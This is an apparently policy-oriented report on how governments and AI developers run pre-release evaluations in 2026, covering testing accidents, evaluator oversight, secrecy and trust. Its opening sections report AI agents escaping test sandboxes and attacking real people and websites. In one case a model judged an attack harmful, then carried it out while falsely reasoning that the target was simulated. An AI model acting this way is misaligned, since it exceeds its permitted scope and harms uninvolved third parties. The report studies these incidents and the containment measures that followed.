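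OpenAI's published counts from UK AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra suggest that an explicit prohibition can help a great deal. But UK AISI's follow-up study, published on 23 October, gives reason to doubt that instructions would have been enough for Mythos 5. The researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation.

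The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that these warnings did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, wrongly stating in its written reasoning that the target was simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of concluding that a simulated target was real. UK AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model continue its task.

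Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. It replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). These percentages apply to a single moment deep in one unusual run, but they are good evidence that the choice of model mattered, because every model started from the same point.

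Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model to recognise where the test ends, and have to enforce the limits through the network instead.

### The pause and the new controls

On 28 July the institute disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It published its findings on 4 August with a 35-page technical report. By then it had contacted GitHub, the code-sharing platform where most of the activity took place. Together they had removed what the agent left behind and notified the users the agent had dealt with. The institute also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

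UK AISI also checked its earlier tests and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by early August, according to iTnews. Evaluators can do this only if they keep detailed logs. Developers may prefer evaluators to delete those logs soon after a test, because the logs record how an unreleased model behaves.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made three changes. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had completed this first phase with help from the NCSC and could resume most evaluation work. The riskiest tests had therefore stopped for about two months. By 1 December, when it published the Zero Energy results, it was again testing models without safeguards.

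The first change was tighter control of internet access. UK AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations, but not in its cyber ranges. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and the ranges have finer controls. Such controls can let an agent download a particular tool but stop it from opening an account or sending a message.

Even a narrow connection out of the sandbox can be a weakness. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test through a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched program packages for them, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion. Testers can reduce this risk by copying the necessary tools into the sandbox before the test and keeping the connection closed, but an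 agent may then lack a tool that nobody expected it to need.

The second change was monitoring that can flag or block an action while a test is running. In July the institute had only general security monitoring, which raised the alarm after data had already left.

The third change was to test design. Staff now check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way. They also assume that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, so they restrict in advance what it could affect.

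An evaluator can go further and simulate the outside world, as UK AISI did in its supply chain test of GPT-6 Astra. That made the test safe to run during the pause, but a model's behaviour is harder to interpret if it treats the environment as a possible simulation. Testing on the live internet gives more realistic results but exposes people who never agreed to take part to some of the risk. For most tests, that exposure is a strong reason to accept a less realistic simulation.

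### Developers, contractors and a shared fault

UK AISI's accident was one of several that summer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached real systems on three occasions during security tests. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the affected organisations it was able to contact had not noticed anything, SC Media reports. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed a similar case. GPT-5.6 Sol had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model mistook a real website for part of the exercise and exploited it, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026).

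All these tests involved Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for developers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was also involved in an incident with a Meta model. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one test scenario. It says it fixed the problem and notified those affected.

Irregular ran the test environment, so it was best placed to find the mistake. The developers supplied highly capable models and relied on Irregular's assurance that the network was isolated. They had as much reason as Irregular to check, since their models would do the damage. The public accounts do not mention a check by either side that would have caught the fault in time. Several customers used the same scenario, so the error affected them all.

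Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly halted its internal ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The company announced on 31 August that external testing had resumed. By then it had built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

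Anthropic also set new conditions for outside testers. They must run tests in hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor them continuously and establish whether each task is possible. Before a test starts, the model must search the sandbox for flaws under close human supervision. This search is particularly useful because a model capable of escaping is also good at finding flaws. In July, UK AISI engineers had similarly used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's research platform.

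With these rules, Anthropic took over some of the tester's control. A developer can reasonably impose them on a contractor it pays, but a government evaluator becomes less independent if the company under test can dictate how to test. Containment rules are acceptable as long as they do not let the developer choose the subjects or withhold a result. A complete ban on internet access would still stop an evaluator from measuring some abilities, so the two sides need a procedure for agreeing on exceptions to the ban.

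OpenAI had another incident in September, when an internal research model exploited a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that by 23 October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

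The new precautions did not stop accidents across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events that October in an outside evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data.

### What the two sides should settle beforehand

A joint programme needs to decide who controls the network, who can stop a run, who notifies victims, who pays for damage and how to protect the model. The three British memoranda do not allocate these duties, and NIST has not published the American agreements. Executive Order 14409 mentions cybersecurity and insider risk, which bear on protecting the model, but leaves the details to a framework. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House does not plan to release that framework.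 The parties may have private terms that cover accidents, but victims cannot rely on them without seeing them.

Whoever runs the test computers should control the network, because they can inspect and change it. In 2026 network controls failed at a government institute, a private contractor and a developer, so no type of organisation has earned complete trust. The other party should be able to check that the network is isolated before anyone switches off the safeguards, and again after any change.

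Both sides should be able to stop a test without asking the other, because a late stop can harm someone outside the test, while a needless one wastes a few hours of computing. The developer can usually stop a run quickly if the model is on its own servers. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately. If so, using those systems to monitor UK AISI's runs might have shortened the incident by days. But the developer would then see the test questions and could stop a run that was about to embarrass it. An agreement could limit the monitoring to actions that leave the sandbox, require the developer to give a written reason for each stop, and have the evaluator keep the logs.

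The evaluator should normally notify those affected by an accident, since it holds the records of what the agent did. The developer can help interpret those records. Prompt notice matters because some victims will not find out any other way, as was the case for the two organisations in Anthropic's review. The agreement should set a deadline in hours for giving notice, even if the two sides have not yet agreed on the cause.

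The evaluator also has to tell other developers. UK AISI uses the same ranges for several companies' models, so a fault that appears during a test of an Anthropic model may have affected earlier tests for OpenAI. SC Media, in a commentary on private testing contracts, proposes three terms that would suit a government programme equally well:

- a dated record of each run, with the version of the test environment, its network rules and the safeguards in force;
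- notice of any serious fault in an environment the customer's tests used, even if it came to light in someone else's test;
- a right to ask which of the customer's past runs the fault affected.

An evaluator that has not kept such records may be unable to answer the last question at all.

Governments have begun to demand reports as well. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The article gives no deadline, penalty or definition of an incident. A duty on developers is also poorly suited to accidents at an evaluator, because the developer may not know about them until the evaluator tells it. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report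 serious incidents. The Act defines these mostly by actual harm, such as death or serious damage to property, so an attack that a careful maintainer stopped would probably not count. Near misses deserve reports too, because they let other evaluators correct the same weakness before it hurts anyone.

Existing law would leave many victims of a testing accident with little compensation. In Britain, a victim could sue the government for negligence by its staff, but courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss, such as the wages of engineers who spend a week looking for an intruder. American law allows negligence claims against the federal government, but not for policy judgements or the acts of independent contractors. An agency could argue that giving a model internet access was a policy judgement. Criminal hacking laws are also unlikely to apply, because they generally require intent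 and the evaluators did not mean to attack anyone.

After an accident, the government evaluator and the developer could each blame the other. A developer that turned off its classifiers at the government's request would say the government had accepted the risk, and the government would reply that the developer knew the model better. A fair division would make the operator of the test environment responsible for faults in it, and the developer responsible for dangerous tendencies in the model that it knew about and did not disclose. The evaluator could compensate victims first and recover the developer's share later, so that someone like a volunteer who maintains free software does not have to work out which of two large organisations to sue.

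Even if the weights stay on the developer's servers, a thief could steal a login that gives access to the model without its safeguards, so such logins should be few, expire quickly and work only from approved machines. Developers need to restrict their own internal access in similar ways. After its incidents, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts that can reach its model weights, ITPro reports.

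Some tests require the evaluator to hold the weights, for instance on a classified network. Encryption and strict limits on who may enter the room help protect them, and the size of the file makes them slower to steal. If the weights fill one terabyte and the network limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, a thief needs more than nine days to send them out, which gives the monitors time to notice. A thief who can carry out a disk avoids that limit, so physical checks are as important as digital ones.

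Evaluators who work on the developer's premises do not need to take anything away. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them and issued devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Working on site suits a review of code and documents better than a test with secret questions, which the evaluator would have to bring into the building.

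## Who oversees the evaluators

Government evaluators make mistakes, as UK AISI's accident in July 2026 showed, and they can come under political pressure. Whether anyone could notice and correct a bad result depends on who sets the test, who judges the result, who can act on it and who learns of it.

| Question | CAISI | NSA process under Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test? | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA; the NSA's director sets the threshold | UK AISI, with the NCSC's advice on some cyber tests |
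| Who judges the result? | CAISI | The NSA's director | UK AISI |
| Who can act on it? | The developer; other officials under separate laws | The developer; officials, who help choose the model's early users | The developer; ministers, if they have other powers |
| Who learns of it? | The developer and other agencies; until mid-2026, often the public | Officials; developers "as appropriate" | The developer and ministers; the public, for selected results |

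None of these bodies can stop a release by itself. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The administration had recently restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. CAISI seems to have run tests only days earlier, but by Transformer's account the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. Better tests would probably not have changed how the decision was made.

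### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. It objects that nobody outside the process has the technical knowledge to catch an error. The director could also decide on a verdict first and then change the threshold to match, because outsiders do not know what the threshold was.

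Other regulators combine the two jobs. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, sets the standards for new medicines and decides which medicines meet them. But it publishes many of its reviews and puts difficult cases to outside advisers, often in public, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA process has no public equivalent of these checks, which is a bigger fault than the double role.

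The federation also criticises the choice of trusted partners, the organisations that get a covered model before the public does. The order gives no criteria for choosing them. A hospital group that officials leave off the list cannot find out why, and until the public release it has to defend its network without a tool that others already have.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI's public reports were the main way for outsiders to check American government testing. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the new executive order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director,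 who coordinates cyber security policy from the White House. They also said White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The White House neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that putting the president's AI agenda into effect was "a whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

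The report does not mention any CAISI publication that helped an attacker. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Rivalry between offices may therefore explain the halt as well as security concerns do.

CAISI continued to test models internally and still published at least one result, its joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, on 23 July. The report found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, which officials in Washington probably welcomed. This one exception does not prove that officials were choosing which findings to release. If they were, the public could be worse off than with no reports at all, because readers would take the published results as typical.

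The halt lasted longer than the temporary reason reported for it. Officials finished the framework under the order by August, when members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

### The undisclosed framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials briefed companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. The White House would not comment on whether it would publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework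 under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that it did not plan to, and that only participating companies would learn the details. An uninvited developer therefore had to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

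The White House argued that parts of the evaluation needed to stay secret and that security tests could involve classified information, but it did not claim that everything was classified. A spokesperson said that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

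In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It still wanted the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the process, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse. On 30 October the cyber director's office replied for all the defendants that it had found 30 records and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents this as a refusal despite the September agreement.

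The office did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small site's summary of the letter and the list, gives these details:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information; privileges for internal advice and presidential communications |
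| A draft executive order of 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | The same privileges, which also cover legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The dates show that officials had begun clearing early users of at least one covered model more than five weeks before they finished the rules. Allen (2026) makes the plaintiff's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writing for Protect Democracy that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get access. The messages support the claim about customers, but they do not show that officials decide which companies may release a model. Participation is voluntary under the order.

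The government's reasons for withholding the messages are plausible. It says the names come from customer lists that the developers supplied in confidence, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would identify targets for anyone trying to steal that access.

The claim that all seven pages of the framework must stay secret is harder to accept. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and the privilege for internal advice normally protects discussion before a decision, not the rules the agency then applies. The privilege for presidential communications is wider and may be the government's better argument. Agencies must also release any part of a record they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The office claims the framework has no such part, even though officials went through it with companies in August. A judge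 can read the document in private and decide, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

### Who directs CAISI

By the autumn it was also unclear who was in charge of CAISI. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

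Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story published on 8 November, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but said that Trump had established an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and had asked his outside science advisers for a report on AI's risks. In both accounts, CAISI was moving closer to the White House, but no official has publicly explained the arrangement.

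Later in November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. CAISI lost one of the two people its officials were supposed to report to, and it is unclear whether Davies wants CAISI to publish again.

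The argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House is reasonable. CAISI had little influence over the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and its results might count for more if its staff worked beside the people who make such decisions. ABC News reports that some people also expect the move to bring more money. The science and cyber offices are at least subject to the Freedom of Information Act, unlike the president's closest advisers.

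The greater risk is that staff who report to political advisers will know which results those advisers want. The critics quoted by the Associated Press fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but an informal arrangement makes it harder to detect, because there may be no written record of who asked for a change, and Congress cannot tell which official to question. If the White House wants to direct CAISI, it should do so formally and in public.

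### What CAISI can afford

CAISI has about $10 million a year, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports no change in that sum in three fiscal years. If a specialist cost $300,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press puts the funding at eight times CAISI's, and the two may have used different years or exchange rates.

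The lack of money affects oversight as well as testing. A small team depends more on the developer's engineers, software and goodwill, so it is less able to contradict the developer. CAISI also relies on companies for political support. OpenAI publicly asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and responsibility. An evaluator that needs a developer's lobbying has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even though OpenAI may just prefer a competent civilian tester to a spy agency.

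CAISI still has no permanent director. The head of NIST is also its acting director, and someone with another full-time job is badly placed to resist a request from the White House.

Transformer observes that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive, but developers choose what goes into those documents, and they could not include anything CAISI found in classified testing.

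### Britain's institute and its ministers

UK AISI has more money and publishes more, but it is no more independent in law. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and no statute protects its existence, budget or reports. Ministers changed its name and focus in 2025 and its department in 2026 without needing a vote in Parliament. By contrast, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, has its independence written into a 2011 law. It often publishes figures that chancellors dislike.

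The institute's closeness to ministers gives it influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer reports that the institute contributes to regulation. But Leung helps produce the institute's findings and then advises the prime minister on what to do about them, so she may find it awkward to tell him that her own institute got something wrong.

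Parliament's oversight is limited because UK AISI cannot compel developers to give it access to their models. A committee can ask why the institute did not test a particular model, but it cannot make the institute demand that model from the developer.

Parliamentary committees can question ministers and officials and publish what they learn. The National Audit Office can also examine whether UK AISI spends its money well. But civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so a committee would struggle to learn that a minister had softened a report. Most MPs cannot read classified results. The Intelligence and Security Committee can, but it operates under a 2013 law that Parliament wrote with the intelligence agencies in mind, a decade before UK AISI existed. Parliament may therefore have no committee that oversees the institute's secret work.

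Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the Cabinet Office, including the institute, but exempts information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, including the NCSC. Much of the institute's most sensitive cyber work would therefore be exempt from disclosure.

The strongest evidence of UK AISI's independence is its publishing record. It reported its own accident within a week, published the bad result on GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after OpenAI launched the model, and described the faults in its Zero Energy test. An institute mainly trying to please developers or protect its reputation would probably have kept some of this quiet. But UK AISI has no public duty to publish, and outsiders cannot count the reports it has held back. There has also been no clear public test of what it would do with a result that embarrassed ministers, such as a serious flaw in a model the government had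 just bought for its own staff.

### How much secrecy is justified

Publishing test results can help attackers. They can follow a detailed account of a jailbreak until the developer fixes the flaw. Even a bare score can help them, because if only one model is reported to be able to break into company networks, criminals learn which one to steal or misuse.

Publication can also make developers less candid. A company that expects the press to report every weakness may share less information with evaluators, who would then find fewer problems. Early results can mislead too, because a rushed test may make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and a later correction will get less attention than the first headline.

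Without publication, outsiders cannot find the evaluator's mistakes. Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. The Trump administration has been in open conflict with Anthropic while working closely with some of its competitors. If officials cleared a rival's trusted partners in a week but took a month to clear Anthropic's, Anthropic could not prove unequal treatment without seeing the rules and the other decisions. An honest government, too, would be unable to prove that it had treated everyone alike. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that decisions with such consequences should be explained in public. He also argues that treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

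Unpredictable oversight can also drive away customers. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about its restrictions on American models. They warned that customers who fear sudden disruption from a "black-box" process may switch to Chinese models, whose weights they can download and keep. Price and quality probably matter more to most buyers, but a business that builds its products on a model needs to know whether it will still have access next month.

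The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions, unfixed flaws and the design of safeguards. It is weaker for results that a developer has already dealt with. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and evaluators could adopt a similar delay. The case is weakest for the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts, how officials choose trusted partners and how a company can object. These rules contain no secrets about any company's model, and criminals would gain little from reading them.

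### Proposals for reform

The quickest remedy would be for the White House to publish an unclassified version of the framework, which would not need a new law. The senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. Officials could then keep the partners' names secret, but applicants could at least tell whether they qualified. Short public summaries of completed evaluations would also help, though the agency that writes a summary also decides what to leave out.

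Reports to legislators can disclose more, because members of the intelligence committees in Congress can read classified material. They could see the threshold, the results and any disagreement between CAISI and the NSA. In their letter, the senators requested an answer within 30 days but could not compel one. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas. But few legislators could spot a badly designed benchmark, so they would need technical staff with clearances.

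Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, already have the power to examine secret programmes and report to Congress. Those at the NSA and the Commerce Department could check whether officials followed their own rules. But their independence has limits, as Trump showed when he dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in the first week of his second term.

The federation proposes using assessors from federally funded research centres, who would be better at judging the tests themselves. It compares its plan with FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government authorises cloud services for its own use. Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor checks the service and officials decide whether to authorise it. The same arrangement would separate the NSA's two jobs. But the assessors would work in secret, so the public would have to trust them as well.

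A law for CAISI would take longest. H.R. 9363, which the House science committee advanced unanimously in June, would provide $20 million a year, double CAISI's present budget. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right figure. Kratsios, of the White House's science office, told Obernolte at a hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

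A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish but not independent, because it would still belong to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. To protect CAISI's findings, Congress would also need to require publication within a fixed time, allow only specific omissions and give the director a fixed term.

Companies have accepted private audits more readily than any other remedy. Illinois law provides for them, and the signatories of the September 2026 White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Reuters reported on 3 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. Under the accord, developers choose and pay their auditors, and the agreement is not legally binding. An audit required by law is stronger because a company cannot cancel it after a bad report.

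The administration is considering more self-regulation. Clayton may let industry leaders set up an organisation to write and enforce safety standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers already have such a body, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired. The commission can reject the body's rules and overturn its penalties. An AI version would need an equally strong government agency above it, and CAISI could not do that job with its present budget and no legal powers.

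Private audits also do little to oversee the evaluators, because they examine the developers. An auditor working for OpenAI could discover that the company had ignored a government warning, but not whether the NSA had set its threshold at the right level or whether someone in the White House had asked CAISI to change a report.

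## What makes trust grow or break

Developers and evaluators work together largely out of public view, so each side has to judge the other mostly by its past conduct. Trust here is a prediction about what the other side will do, and it helps to split that prediction into parts that someone could check.

### What each side can check

A developer needs the evaluator to keep secrets, test competently and use the findings only for the agreed purpose. The evaluator needs the developer to hand over the real model on time and fix any problems found in testing.

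| Expectation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator keeps secrets | Logins expire on time, and access records match the agreed list of staff | Details of an unreleased model reach the press or a rival |
| The evaluator is competent | The developer's engineers can reproduce the reported flaws | False alarms, accidents, or serious flaws that others find soon after launch |
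| The evaluator does not use findings for other ends | Results go only to the agencies named in the agreement | A result turns up in a contract dispute or an enforcement case |
| The developer hands over the real model | The released model behaves like the tested one | Tests repeated after launch give very different results |
| The developer is on time | Testing starts weeks before launch | Access starts when the launch date can no longer move |
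| The developer repairs what is found | The attack and its variants fail in a second test | The attack works again after an update |

Competence and repair are the easiest to check because both leave technical evidence. The 2025 red-teaming gave OpenAI and Anthropic good reason to think the two institutes were competent, since the companies' engineers could confirm the flaws the institutes found and fix them. UK AISI's accident in July 2026 was evidence against its competence.

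How well CAISI and UK AISI protect developers' secrets is harder to judge. No theft of a developer's model from either institute is publicly known, but a careful thief would leave no sign, and a rival that copied a training method would be unlikely to disclose it.

An evaluator can check that it received the real model by putting the same few hundred prompts to the test version and the released one. The developer could also give the evaluator a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model. However, a harmless last-minute update changes the hash as much as a drastic one, and someone still has to confirm that the model on the developer's servers matches it.

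The use of findings for other purposes is probably the hardest to monitor, because a government has so many possible uses for them. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers taking part under Executive Order 14409 may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Three days after that order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Agencies that help to test a model may therefore also want to use it.

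### When sharing pays

A simple rule shows how these expectations could affect a developer's choice. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no company is known to decide this way. The developer shares an unreleased model if

G > p × C

where G is the expected gain from the flaws that evaluators find, p is the chance that sharing leads to a leak or a costly delay, and C is what the leak or delay would cost. With a gain of 5 and a cost of 200, in millions of dollars, say, sharing pays only if p is below 5/200, or 2.5%.

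The developer's expectations about the evaluator affect these numbers. A more competent evaluator finds more flaws, which raises G. One that protects confidential information lowers p. The risk that it will pass findings to a hostile agency raises both p and C. The developer's own conduct also matters, because it gains nothing from learning of a flaw that it never repairs.

The developer does not know p and has to estimate it from experience. Suppose it starts by treating a new evaluator as if it had already run 20 tests, one of which had gone badly. After each real test it updates the estimate to

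(1 + bad episodes) / (20 + tests)

| Record so far | Estimated chance of trouble | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 1/20 = 5% | 10 | Withhold |
| 20 clean tests | 1/40 = 2.5% | 5 | Break-even |
| 40 clean tests | 1/60 = 1.7% | 3.3 | Share |
| 40 clean tests, then a leak | 2/61 = 3.3% | 6.6 | Withhold |
| The same, then 20 more clean tests | 2/81 = 2.47% | 4.9 | Share, just |

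One leak reverses a developer's decision to trust an evaluator after 40 clean tests, and the evaluator needs 20 more clean tests to regain that trust. Developers are right to react so strongly when the possible loss is 40 times the gain, because even a small change in the probability of a leak matters.

A developer that withholds every model after a leak never sees the 20 clean tests that would change its mind. The two sides can start again with something less valuable, such as an already released model. If testing that model brings a gain of 2 and a leak would bring a loss of only 20, sharing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is below 10%. An evaluator whose estimated chance is 3.3% can then begin to rebuild its record.

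Real developers can look at how an evaluator handles an accident, not just count episodes. Reporting it quickly and correcting the cause is some evidence that another accident is less likely, while hiding it is evidence of the opposite. The developer's rule also leaves out the benefit to the public. If the flaws found in a test would save everyone else 50, the public would want the developer to share whenever the chance of trouble is below about 27%, but the developer's own limit is 2.5%. That gap is an argument for a legal duty to share, or for a government to pay part of the cost of a leak.

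### British access in 2026

UK AISI had a good record when the dispute over its access began. It had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

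Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, UK AISI did not get access, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested in advance.

In July, one of Anthropic's models attacked real people from UK AISI's computers. The accident may have made Anthropic less inclined to press for an exception, but it does not explain why the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States. Anthropic told the institute about that restriction and went on cooperating over the accident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presented UK AISI's unflattering findings and appeared on the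 same day in October that Anthropic published its own. An OpenAI model had also misbehaved in the July runs, and OpenAI still gave the institute Astra a few weeks later.

Some officials in London suspected that Anthropic had denied Britain access to a new AI model at Washington's request, though they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of a Financial Times report. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to new models.

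On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's reason: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

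That claim is compatible with British testing of Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Astra if American agencies went first each time. A right to go first can still leave the second tester with no time. If the American review takes 30 days, Britain gets ten days with a model that is ready 40 days before launch and none with a model that is ready 30 days before. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that both companies had just launched new models on 22 September. British testers could therefore easily fall a whole generation behind.

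The administration dropped its request within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report on 11 October. Reuters, in a summary carried by The Straits Times, wrote that developers could now share models with Britain "without running afoul" of the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that he credited talks with the US government and the developers, including a gathering King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

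UK AISI lost access because a third party objected, and regained it after diplomacy removed the objection. Nobody suggested that the quality of its testing had played a part in either change, and its relations with OpenAI and Anthropic looked much the same from August through October.

The decision rule needs another term to cover this case:

G > p × C + q × S

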